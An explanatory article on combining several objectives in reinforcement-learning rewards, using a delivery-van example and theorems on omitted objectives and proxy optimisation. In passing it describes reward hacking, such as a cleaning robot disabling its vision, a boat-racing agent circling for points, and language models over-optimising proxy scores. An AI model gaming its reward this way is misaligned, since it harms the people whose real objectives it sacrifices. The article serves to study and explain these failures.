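# Reward functions with several objectives, and what happens when one is left out

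## How a reward function combines objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program receives a number, called the reward, after each action and gradually comes to favour actions that lead to a larger total, without being told which action is right. Engineers have applied the method to video games, robots and language models, and researchers have tried it in simulation on driving, traffic control and insulin dosing. The reward has to represent everything the designer cares about, which in most real tasks includes conflicting objectives, such as speed and fuel economy.

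Take a van that delivers parcels without a driver. The program that controls it is the agent. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action, such as braking or accelerating, in each situation on the road. The reward function is the formula that gives the agent a score at each step, and the total over one trip is the return. In the notation of Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a study of the reward functions that researchers write for self-driving cars,

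return = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where R is the reward function and each term depends on the situation before a step, the action, and the situation after it. Two trips under the same policy can turn out differently, so training looks for the policy with the highest return on average. Even a perfect learning method, as Knox and colleagues put it, is "only as good as the performance metric it is optimizing".

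The company that owns the van has objectives, meaning outcomes it cares about: prompt delivery, low energy use and no collisions. For each one, the designer has to pick an attribute, a measured quantity that stands for the objective, such as trip time in minutes. Knox and colleagues list more objectives for an ordinary car: progress to the destination, time spent driving, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on people outside the car and on the climate. The right balance among these can also differ between regions or manufacturers.

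The designer then has to turn the attributes into one score, usually with a weighted sum, which multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. By setting the weights, the designer decides, knowingly or not, how many minutes of delay are worth one more unit of energy, or one more chance in a million of hitting somebody. Minutes, energy and injuries share no natural unit, and Knox and colleagues suggest that this is partly why researchers so often set weights by trial and error. They tentatively propose expressing every attribute in money. There is precedent for this, since government agencies already price small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. A common unit would still leave open whether the attributes should be added at all, because if success means arriving without a collision, a fast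 trip does not make up for a crash.

### The best speed for a delivery van

Suppose the van has to cover 100 km at a steady speed of v kilometres per hour, and only time and energy matter. The trip takes 100/v hours. If the company values an hour at 20 dollars, time costs it 2000/v. Air resistance grows with the square of the speed, and so does the energy needed to overcome it over a fixed distance, so let v² be the measure of energy and 0.005 its weight. Then

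cost = 2000/v + 0.005 v²

and the return is the same figure with a minus sign in front.

Driving faster lowers the time cost and raises the energy cost. At the best speed, a slight increase saves as much time cost as it adds in energy cost, so 2000/v² = 0.01v. That gives v³ = 200,000, or about 58 km/h. Time then costs 34.2 and energy 17.1, for a total of 51.3. In this example, the formula is the true reward, the score that covers everything the designer cares about. People hardly ever write down the full true reward outside invented examples.

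Each row of the table except the last gives the speed that minimises one version of the cost. The last column gives the cost of that speed under the true formula.

| What the reward counts | Speed | Time cost | Energy cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and energy, correct weights | 58 km/h | 34.2 | 17.1 | 51.3 |
| Time, and energy at half its weight | 74 km/h | 27.1 | 27.1 | 54.3 |
| Time, and a poor measure of energy | 82 km/h | 24.5 | 33.3 | 57.8 |
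| Time only | 150 km/h | 13.3 | 112.5 | 125.8 |
| No optimisation, a cautious fixed speed | 40 km/h | 50.0 | 8.0 | 58.0 |

### A wrong weight, a missing objective, a poor measure

Misweighting means including the right objectives with the wrong relative importance. If the designer halves the energy weight, the faulty formula's best speed rises to about 74 km/h and the true cost rises to 54.3, about 6 per cent above the optimum. If the designer doubles the weight instead, the van slows to 46 km/h, at a true cost of 53.9. The cost curve is almost flat near its lowest point, so moderate errors in the weight add little to the true cost. The designer would have to cut the energy weight to a little over a third of its proper value before the van did as badly as one driven at 40 km/h.

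Dropping the energy term altogether leaves only 2000/v, which has no lowest point because every extra kilometre per hour reduces it. The van speeds up until something other than the reward stops it, in this example its top speed of 150 km/h. Compared with the best speed, this saves 20.9 in time but adds 95.4 in energy. The true cost of 125.8 is more than twice that of the cautious 40 km/h, so the company would have done better not to optimise at all. Energy has become an omitted objective, something the designer cares about that has no term in the reward. The resulting behaviour is degenerate, meaning that it scores well by pushing something else to an extreme the designer would reject.

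Omitting a term is algebraically the same as giving it a weight of zero, but any positive weight creates some speed at which energy begins to outweigh time. The designer would have to cut the energy weight to about 6 per cent of its proper value before the van would drive at 150 km/h. With no energy term, only the machine or the road limits the van's speed, so the damage depends on that limit. A van with a limiter set at 80 km/h would have a true cost of 57 under the time-only reward, and the designer might never notice the omission.

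The remaining fault is harder to see on paper, because the reward includes the right objective at a sensible weight but measures it badly. Suppose the designer assumes that energy cost rises linearly with speed and enters it as 0.3 v. This is exactly right at 60 km/h and within about a fifth of the true figure between 50 and 70 km/h, so a few test drives at those speeds would not reveal the error. Above 70 km/h it understates the cost more and more, and the van settles at 82 km/h. Measuring energy by the hours the motor runs would be worse. Those hours fall as the van goes faster, so the "energy" term would push the van towards its top speed.

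Real attributes go wrong in less obvious ways. Knox and colleagues tried to define an attribute for progress to the destination. They began with the natural candidate, the share of the route covered in each step, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. But a car that always stops exactly halfway and a car that completes half its trips and never starts the others both average one half. As passengers, Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second car, and a parcel delivery company would presumably agree. Obedience to the law was also hard to define, because its penalties include fines, lost hours and sometimes jail. Passenger experience was difficult too, because a driver who brakes late but safely can still frighten everyone in the car, and satisfaction surveys rely on biased self-report.

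Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) give a related classification in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, which reports experiments with deliberately faulty rewards. They use "misweighting" in the sense above, and call a fault "ontological" when the reward captures the same concept through a different quantity. For example, a city could define traffic congestion as long average commutes or as low average speed. The two usually move together, but they can diverge when a few vehicles wait so that many others keep moving. They also describe faults of scope, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

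These categories overlap. The highway-only reward measures congestion poorly, but one could also say it omits the local streets, and Pan and colleagues classify a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost as "ontological". A workable test is to treat an objective as missing if no term in the reward gets worse when the objective does, whatever the terms are called.

### Why an omitted objective tends to an extreme

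Stuart Russell gave the best-known statement of the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment published on Edge.org. When a system optimises over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." His wider argument, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, is that the danger comes from a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions when "quality" refers only to the objective it has. The van example is consistent with this, since a half-trained agent that had only reached 90 km/h on the time-only reward would have a true cost of 62.7, about half that of the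 fully trained one.

Two years later Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described the same problem from the designer's side. Their example is a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. They argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the others. The robot gets the same reward whether or not it knocks over the vase, so it will probably do so if that is quicker. The designer can add a penalty for the vase, but a room holds many other things a robot could damage, such as walls and electrical sockets, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list and penalise them all.

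Indifference to an omitted objective leads to an extreme only when sacrificing that objective increases the reward, though Amodei and colleagues point out that even a tiny advantage is enough. A robot with a clear path leaves the vase where it is, and a van whose reward omits paint colour has no reason to repaint itself. The objectives that are included can also protect an omitted one. If tyre wear rises with speed, a reward that penalises energy use also protects the tyres, because it favours slower driving. The "often" in Russell's sentence therefore matters, since the harm from an omission depends on what the omitted objective trades off against and what else constrains it.

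### Proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

Nobody can write out the true reward for a real van, so the designer trains it on a proxy reward, a formula that stands in for the true one. Pan and colleagues observe that designers choose proxies because they are easier to measure or optimise. For example, a video site that cares about its users' well-being counts clicks and viewing time instead. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering language models and related systems, defines a proxy as faulty when it does not rank outcomes in the same order as the true reward. By this criterion, the time-only reward is badly faulty because it ranks 150 km/h above 40, and the half-weight reward is mildly faulty because it ranks 74 above 58.

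Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its vision. Knox and colleagues fairly object that the term blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed formula, but the term remains in common use.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses. Under ordinary conditions, using more bleach may well mean more cleaning, but this reward may lead the robot to pour bleach down the drain.

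The same thing happens to the van during training. It starts at 40 km/h on the time-only reward. As it speeds up to 58 km/h, the proxy improves and the true cost falls from 58 to 51.3, so a designer would conclude that the reward works. Above 58 km/h, the proxy keeps improving but the true cost rises. By about 82 km/h, the true cost is back at its starting value, and the van is still far below its limit. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for continuing to maximise a proxy past the point where the true reward starts to fall. Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in language models, where a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training but strong optimisation later breaks the link.

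The van example is invented, so it doesn't show how often real designers make these mistakes or how much harm follows. Theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, the attributes a reward leaves out fall to their minimum. Experimenters have trained language models on several rewards at once, and have trained agents in simulated tasks, including a boat-racing agent that circled for points instead of finishing the course. Other researchers have audited published reward functions and studied the engineers who write them, and there are case reports from systems in use. In a separate literature, researchers have tested remedies: simulation testing, expert input, rewards learned from people, and agents that account for the possibility that their reward is incomplete.

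## What theory says about putting several objectives into one number

A designer can list every objective, measure each one well and still find that no weighted sum picks the right policy. Suppose the delivery van now carries a passenger, and the company scores each trip from 0 to 10 for speed and for comfort. It can choose from three policies. Policy A drives as fast as the road allows and scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, written (10, 0). Policy B drives very slowly and scores (0, 10). Policy C is a compromise that scores (4, 4).

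### What a weighted sum cannot select

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. A, B and C are all on it, because moving from any one of them to another raises one score and lowers the other. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that the objectives alone cannot determine which policy on the front to choose. To choose one, somebody has to say how the objectives trade off.

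If the designer gives speed a weight of w and comfort a weight of 1 − w, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C scores 4 whatever the weights are. Since either w or 1 − w is at least one half, the better of A and B always scores at least 5. So no weights make C the best, even though a company that wanted every trip to be tolerable in both speed and comfort would choose it.

On a graph of speed against comfort, C lies below the straight line from A to B. A weighted sum can only select policies on the outer edge of the graph, the part that a string stretched around the points would touch. If the compromise had scored (6, 6), the weighted sum would have selected it for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Instead, the choice jumps from B to A when w passes one half. A designer tuning the weights by trial and error would see the van either crawl or race, and might keep looking for a setting in between,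 although none exists.

The earlier van example's time-and-energy problem has no such gap, because its trade-off curve bends the other way and every speed up to the limit is best for some pair of weights. But trial and error can miss good policies in any task. Hayes and colleagues describe two studies of a wet clutch, which engineers wanted to engage quickly and smoothly. The original study used one combined reward and got acceptable results. A later study compared several ways of combining the two aims and found some better policies.

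### Average outcomes and single trips

The company could also toss a coin before each trip and run A on heads and B on tails. Over many trips this averages (5, 5), which beats C on both objectives. But no passenger gets a (5, 5) trip, because each trip is either frightening or extremely long.

Whether the coin is better than C depends on when the company applies its judgement. Let u be a utility function, a rule that turns a list of scores into one number, and let G be the list of scores from one trip. The company can maximise either of these:

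utility of the average outcome = u(average of G)

average utility of outcomes = average of u(G)

The table takes u to be the lower of the two scores, so that a trip is only as good as its worse side.

| Policy | Average (speed, comfort) | Equally weighted sum | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
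| Coin toss between A and B | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Hayes and colleagues use a commuter to illustrate the choice between scoring the average outcome and averaging the scores of individual outcomes. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be good enough by itself. Medical treatment is like the second case, since a patient may get only one course of it. With a weighted sum, the two quantities are always equal, so the designer does not have to choose between them.

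*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a starker example, in which the policy with the higher average on both objectives has zero utility in every run. Utility can also be calculated over periods shorter than a trip. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third option, the default in ordinary reinforcement learning, which applies the utility function at each time step and adds up the results. A van that drove very fast for half of the trip and very slowly for the other half could score (5, 5) for the whole trip and still have zero utility at every time step.

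An agent judged on whole trips needs a running total of its scores to choose well. If the first half of a trip was fast and rough, for example, the second half should be smooth. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) argues that such an agent may therefore need the reward signal even after training has ended.

### Units and scales

A weight sets how much one unit of an objective counts, so its meaning changes whenever the unit changes. In the earlier van formula, an hour costs 20 dollars. If an engineer starts logging trip time in minutes but keeps the weight at 20, time counts for 60 times too much. The calculated best speed rises to 229 km/h, so the van drives at its limit of 150 km/h, as it did when the designer left energy out.

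Rescaling every attribute to run from 0 to 1 removes the units, but the effect of the weights then depends on the range used for the rescaling. If the van's tests covered speeds from 40 to 100 km/h, equal weights on rescaled time and energy give a best speed of about 65 km/h. If the tests went up to 150 km/h, the same weights give about 83 km/h.

If designers know the range of each score, they can work out what a bonus can outweigh. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for search agents, which are language models that look up information before they answer. Both the score for the answer and the bonus for finding useful material run from 0 to 1, and the bonus gets a weight of 0.25, so a perfect answer always outranks a worthless one. The bonus can still change the order when answers are closer in quality. For example, an answer that scores 0.5 with the full bonus totals 0.75 and beats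 an answer that scores 0.7 with none. Before choosing a weight, the researchers tried several on 3,840 saved runs to see how often the ranking changed.

Even with the units right, adjusting a weight gives poor control over the result. Hayes and colleagues warn that doubling the reward for power output will not simply double the power. Doubling the value of an hour shortens the van's trip by only about a fifth. In some experiments with language models, adjusting the weights has failed to steer the result.

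### Hard constraints and strict priorities

Many people find it easier to set a limit than a price. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer ask for the highest speed subject to an average comfort of at least some level c. The usual method turns the limit back into a weight. The agent maximises

average speed score + λ × (average comfort score − c)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, starts at zero or some small value. The training program measures comfort at intervals. It raises λ when comfort is below c and lowers it, though never below zero, when comfort is above c.

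In the time-and-energy example, the company could remove the energy weight from its formula and instead cap energy use at the amount the van uses at 58 km/h. With λ at zero, the van drives at 150 km/h and exceeds the cap, so λ rises and the van slows down. Once the van reaches 58 km/h, λ settles at 0.005, so training has recovered the energy weight in the original formula from the cap the designer chose.

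But at each moment the agent is still maximising a weighted sum, so the method misses the same options that a weighted sum misses. Take A, B and C again and require an average comfort of 4. With a weight of λ on comfort, A scores 10, B scores 10λ and C scores 4 + 4λ. A wins when λ is below 1 and B wins when it is above 1, so λ hovers around 1 while the van switches between the two. C never wins. The best mixture under this constraint uses A on 60 per cent of trips and B on the rest, which averages 6 for speed and 4 for comfort. It meets the constraint, but six passengers in ten have no comfort at all. A company that wants a comfort of 4 on every trip has to apply the constraint to each trip instead of to the average.

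A strict priority ordering, or lexicographic ordering, uses no exchange rate between objectives. It compares policies on the top objective and looks at the next one only to break a tie. Measured quantities hardly ever tie exactly, so under "safety first, then speed", a policy that is safer by one chance in a billion beats one that is twice as fast. Designers therefore tend to add a threshold, so that the next objective counts once the top one is good enough.

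A reward meant to prioritize some objectives over others is easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas and scores them against nine yes-or-no criteria, five primary and four secondary. If an idea meets at least four of the primary criteria, the reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, the reward is the number it meets out of all nine. The stated aim is to stop the secondary criteria from diluting the primary ones. But as written, an idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria gets 7, while an idea that meets all nine gets 5.

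### Rewards that only help the agent learn

Designers also add terms that don't represent any objective. If the van gets a reward only on arrival, it may wander for a long time before it first arrives, so the designer adds a bonus for each kilometre towards the destination. This is called reward shaping, and auditors have found a good deal of it in published driving rewards. The bonus becomes one more term in the sum, and the agent may pursue it instead of the destination. Klassen's lecture slides (2016) quote a 1998 report by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

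The standard solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher closer to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number, usually slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. If γ is 1, the bonus is the change in potential. Riding in a circle returns the cyclist to its starting potential, so the gains and losses cancel.

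The cancellation also works with discounting. Each step adds the potential of the situation it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount, so over a run of T steps the bonuses sum to γᵀΦ(final situation) − Φ(starting situation). If the designer sets the potential of every final situation to zero, the total is −Φ(starting situation), which the agent cannot influence. Every policy's return then shifts by the same constant, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that a bonus of any other form can change the best policy in some environment, apart from trivial changes such as rescaling the whole reward.

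The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how the agent learns it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves that, for common learning methods, this kind of shaping has the same effect as giving the agent Φ as its initial estimate of how good each situation is. A misleading Φ can therefore slow learning.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested this on small grid maps, including one where a line of lava with a single gap blocks the way to the goal. On the lava map, a potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no detectable gain over training without shaping, and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. This can happen because the potential was zero in final situations, such as death in the lava, and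 negative everywhere else. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earned an immediate bonus of about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step forwards. Lava is still a bad choice over a whole run, but an agent early in training has not learned that yet. In 20 runs with a bonus that rewarded approaching the goal but did not penalize retreating, no agent learned the task.

Many bonuses used in practice do not have the protected form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards written by language models and states that they lack that guarantee because they include terms such as penalties for stagnation. It adds that a bonus given at every step can encourage an agent to prolong the task.

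### Whether one number is enough

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They wrote that a scalar (single-number) reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

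In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. Their main technical objection was that weighted sums cannot select policies like C and that no single number can represent strict priorities. They added that an agent that keeps its objectives separate can adapt quickly when its goals change, and that animals have separate drives for hunger and pain.

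The objection about C has force only when single trips matter or when randomising is unacceptable, as it would be for a patient whose doctor picked medicines by lot. If only averages matter and the company may toss coins, the coin toss beats C on both objectives and nobody should want C. The argument from animals is also largely inconclusive. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) sides with the critics, but concedes that a fixed formula can merge several drives into one number and that weights which vary with circumstances can be included in the agent's description of its situation.

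Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what a goal has to be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a reward function can reproduce the ranking exactly when it meets five conditions:

- Completeness: the goal ranks any two options or counts them as equal.
- Transitivity: the ranking has no cycles.
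- Independence: if the goal prefers X to Y, it still does after both are mixed with the same third option at the same odds.
- Continuity: if X beats Y and Y beats Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four conditions are the classical axioms of expected utility theory. These alone guarantee that a reward exists, but it may depend on the entire history. With the last condition, the reward can be computed from the latest step alone. There is also a version of the proof that the proof checker Lean can verify.

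Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can break independence, as the three van policies illustrate. Under the rule "maximise speed with an average comfort of at least 4", C beats A, because A breaks the rule. Mixing each of them half and half with B turns C into (2, 7) and A into (5, 5). Both mixtures are permitted, and the one with A is faster, so the preference reverses. Strict priorities break continuity, because no gamble that risks any safety can be as good as a perfectly safe option. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to reject goals that are incomparable or incommensurable.

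In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask which ways of combining several reward functions can be reduced to a single reward. They prove that only weighted sums can. Priority orderings, constraints and "maximise the worst score" cannot, except in degenerate cases. The result assumes that the single reward depends only on the current situation and action, and that it ranks all policies correctly, including the bad ones. It depends heavily on the second assumption. If the reward only has to make the right policy score best, they note, some reward will do so for any policy that takes a fixed action in each situation. A designer could get C by rewarding the van for each action C would take, but would have to know C already. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter test because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex task, so the ranking of the others matters.

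Skalse and Abate also contradict Silver and his co-authors on risk. A cautious person may prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, and economists model this with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that, if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no reward of the same restricted kind can turn the original returns into such a utility for every conceivable sequence of events. A reward can sometimes do this in a particular environment, but the designer would need to know that environment in detail.

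In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) found that even simple addition can cause problems when the objectives have different discount factors. In his example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the discounted values gives 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing once and then working forever, and 1.00 for playing forever. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But it makes the same calculation every day, so it ends up playing forever, the worst of the three plans.

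Pitis proves that no combined preference avoids this problem in general if it has to satisfy the classical axioms, let the agent keep to its plans, treat two options as equal whenever they are equal on every objective, and ignore the past. A weighted sum is justified if all the discount factors are equal. Otherwise, each objective's weight has to shrink over time by that objective's discount factor. After one day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70, while another day of play followed by work is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working. Updating the weights this way requires storing one extra number per objective.

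Much of the dispute is therefore about what the reward may depend on. If the agent's description of its situation includes running totals or Pitis's shrinking weights, a single number can express caution about risk, the worst score on each trip, and objectives with different time horizons. Even with this extra memory, it cannot express strict priorities or constraints on averages, because those conflict with continuity or independence themselves.

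Hayes and colleagues have a more practical objection, which applies even where one number would do. When engineers fix the formula in advance, they settle trade-offs that belong to somebody else, such as a government deciding how to run a reservoir. Hayes and colleagues would often rather have the agent learn a set of policies and let people choose among them. In one of their imagined cases, a traffic controller treats a city's pollution as a single objective. Somebody then notices high levels around a school on a map of the results, and the city adds a separate objective for sensitive areas. Keeping the original objectives separate would not have revealed the problem, because none of them measured pollution around the school on its own.

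## Theorems on leaving an objective out

Russell wrote that an optimiser will "often" push the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, set out assumptions under which it always does. Other theorists have disputed how much follows from this and proved related results about rewards that include every objective but balance them badly. Some of the theorems show only that a harmful proxy exists, not that a designer is likely to write one. Several also describe the end point of unlimited optimisation but not what happens before it.

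### A world with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by a list of attributes that people want more of. In their example, a website chooses which posts to show, and its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility, which corresponds to the true reward, is a score for the state of the world that rises whenever any attribute rises.

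The attributes draw on the same resources, such as users' attention and screen space. Raising any attribute uses more resources, and a state of the world is feasible only if the resources it uses stay within a fixed limit. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

The designer gives the agent a proxy that includes only some of the attributes and increases with each one it includes. The agent then changes the world bit by bit, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the agent does this. They prove that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state.

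The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent settles on a state in which an omitted attribute, say well-being, is still above its minimum. Lowering well-being slightly would free resources that the agent could spend on slightly more revenue, which would raise the proxy. The agent would therefore not have settled on that state.

This argument assumes that resources can be transferred from any attribute to any other. A referee for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, complained that the result depends heavily on assumptions of this kind. The theorem does not apply to the delivery van's paint, for example, because repainting the van would not make it faster. Nor does it apply to the tyres if the reward penalises energy use, because wearing them out by speeding would use more energy. Another referee objected that the model assumes an agent that can do almost anything, while engineers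 build and test systems for particular tasks. That objection applies more to the single-task systems of the time than to general-purpose agents, though any agent can only sacrifice what its actions affect.

### The website in numbers

Let true utility be the sum of the four attributes, and let their squares add up to at most 100, so that each extra unit of an attribute uses more resources than the one before. Each attribute has a lower bound of 0, because the model requires resource use to rise with each attribute, and the square of a negative number falls as the number rises. The best feasible state has every attribute at 5, for a true utility of 20.

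Suppose the proxy is revenue plus engagement. It is highest when revenue and engagement are both about 7.07 and diversity and well-being are 0, which gives a true utility of 14.1 wherever the agent started. Suppose all four attributes start at 4.5. Their squares add up to 81, below the limit of 100, so some resources are unused. If the agent uses those first, revenue and engagement rise to about 5.45 each without lowering diversity or well-being, and true utility rises from 18 to 19.9. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by taking resources from diversity and well-being, and true utility falls to 14.1 by the time the proxy reaches its maximum.

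| Starting level of each attribute | True utility at the start | After using spare resources | At the highest proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 18 | 19.9 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 19.7 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 12 | 18.8 | 14.1 |

A designer who checked the site when the spare resources ran out would be pleased in all three cases. The site that started at 3 also ends up better off than it began, despite losing all its diversity and community well-being.

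### When the loss has no limit

The lower bounds of 0 limit the damage to the website. Without them it could be much worse, as a smaller example from Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes clear. The world has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, and true utility is x + y. The resource limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

and the proxy counts only happiness. If beauty cannot go below 0, the agent stops with beauty at 0 and happiness at about 4.25. If beauty could go down to −100, the agent would take it there, because that would let happiness rise to 4.32. True utility would drop from 4.25 to about −96 for a gain of 0.07 in the proxy.

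Some omissions do no harm. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. Each unit of x given up makes room for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility, even though it drives x to its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a condition that separates the two kinds of case. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of states that respect the resource limit and have a true utility of at least u is compact, ignoring the lower bounds. A compact set includes its own boundary and does not extend to infinity. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. The happiness and beauty example meets the condition when true utility is x + y. It does not when true utility is x + 2y, because x can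 fall forever while y rises to compensate.

Every incomplete proxy can cause unlimited loss if and only if, for every level u, the set of states with a true utility of at least u is compact. Unlimited loss in this theorem means that optimising the proxy eventually takes true utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound. Compactness leads to this loss because a compact set contains a state with the highest proxy score. From that state, the agent can lower an omitted attribute a little more and raise a proxy attribute, reaching a higher proxy score than any state in the set. An agent that keeps raising the proxy must therefore leave the set.

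Diminishing returns tend to produce compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds if, for each attribute, the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The result also assumes some technical conditions, including that each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use. An agent that puts all its resources into two attributes then gains less and less utility from each additional unit, while the utility lost by taking each unit from the other attributes does not shrink.

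### Neth's objection and his alternative

Neth argues that compactness is too weak and too strong to explain why optimising a proxy goes wrong. It is too weak because it does not imply that anyone ends up worse off. The website example meets the condition, yet the site that started at 3 gains 2.1 overall. Unlimited loss requires an omitted attribute that can fall a long way, and in this example none can fall below 0. Similarly, a speed limiter caps the van owner's loss when the reward leaves out energy.

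Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes any true utility that has a floor. Suppose that once things are bad enough, making them worse hardly matters, so that utility flattens out as the total falls. The ranking of states is unchanged, and a fall from 18 to 14.1 is still a loss. But if the resource limit allows an attribute to fall without limit, as it does in the general model, the attribute can now do so without taking utility below the floor. The set of acceptable states is then unbounded, so it is not compact. Neth argues that proxies can obviously do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

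He proposes two replacements. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. The agent takes every omitted attribute to its minimum, so it cannot end in a best state. The website meets this condition from any starting state because its best state has all four attributes at 5. The agent ends 5.9 short of that state.

Actual Balance guarantees that proxy optimisation ends in a state worse than the start. It holds if some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. On the website, the best total with one attribute at 0 is 17.3, reached by setting the other three to 5.77. Starting all four at 4.5 gives a total of 18, so Actual Balance holds and a loss is certain. Starting them at 3 gives 12, so the condition fails. A loss can still occur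 without Actual Balance. For example, starting them at 4 gives 16, which is below 17.3, but the agent still ends lower, at 14.1.

Whether Actual Balance holds in practice depends on how good the status quo is. Neth finds it plausible because the world is at least somewhat well-rounded. His example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. If its papers currently have some significance, he suggests, no increase in their number would make up for losing all that significance. The argument is weaker where the status quo is poor, as on the website that started at 3.

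Neth also uses the shortfall from the best state to judge whether a proxy is worth replacing. The website's owners should pay to measure diversity and well-being, and to work out how much they matter, if this would cost less than the equivalent of 5.9 units of utility. Otherwise the crude proxy is the better choice, assuming they intend to optimise fully.

### Gains before losses

All these results are about where the agent ends up. As Neth points out, they give no rate, so a designer cannot use them to work out whether the decline starts after a day or a century. Any claim about the short run requires an assumption about the route the agent takes.

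A further theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which increasing an incomplete proxy also increases true utility. They call an attribute sensitive if allocating a small amount of resources to it adds a lot of true utility. Suppose the proxy counts the most sensitive attributes and values them correctly, and the agent lowers an omitted attribute only when it must do so to increase the counted ones. Then there is a region around the starting state in which any increase in the proxy also increases true utility.

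The website example shows this if the site starts with diversity and well-being at 6.4 each and revenue and engagement at 3 each. Those levels use up all the resources and give a true utility of 18.8. Moving resources into revenue and engagement raises true utility to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then lowers it to 14.1. Because the proxy is a good guide at first, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell favour updating it as the agent works.

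The assumption about waste matters because an agent that destroyed a great deal of diversity for very little revenue would also raise the proxy, but it would do harm from the first step.

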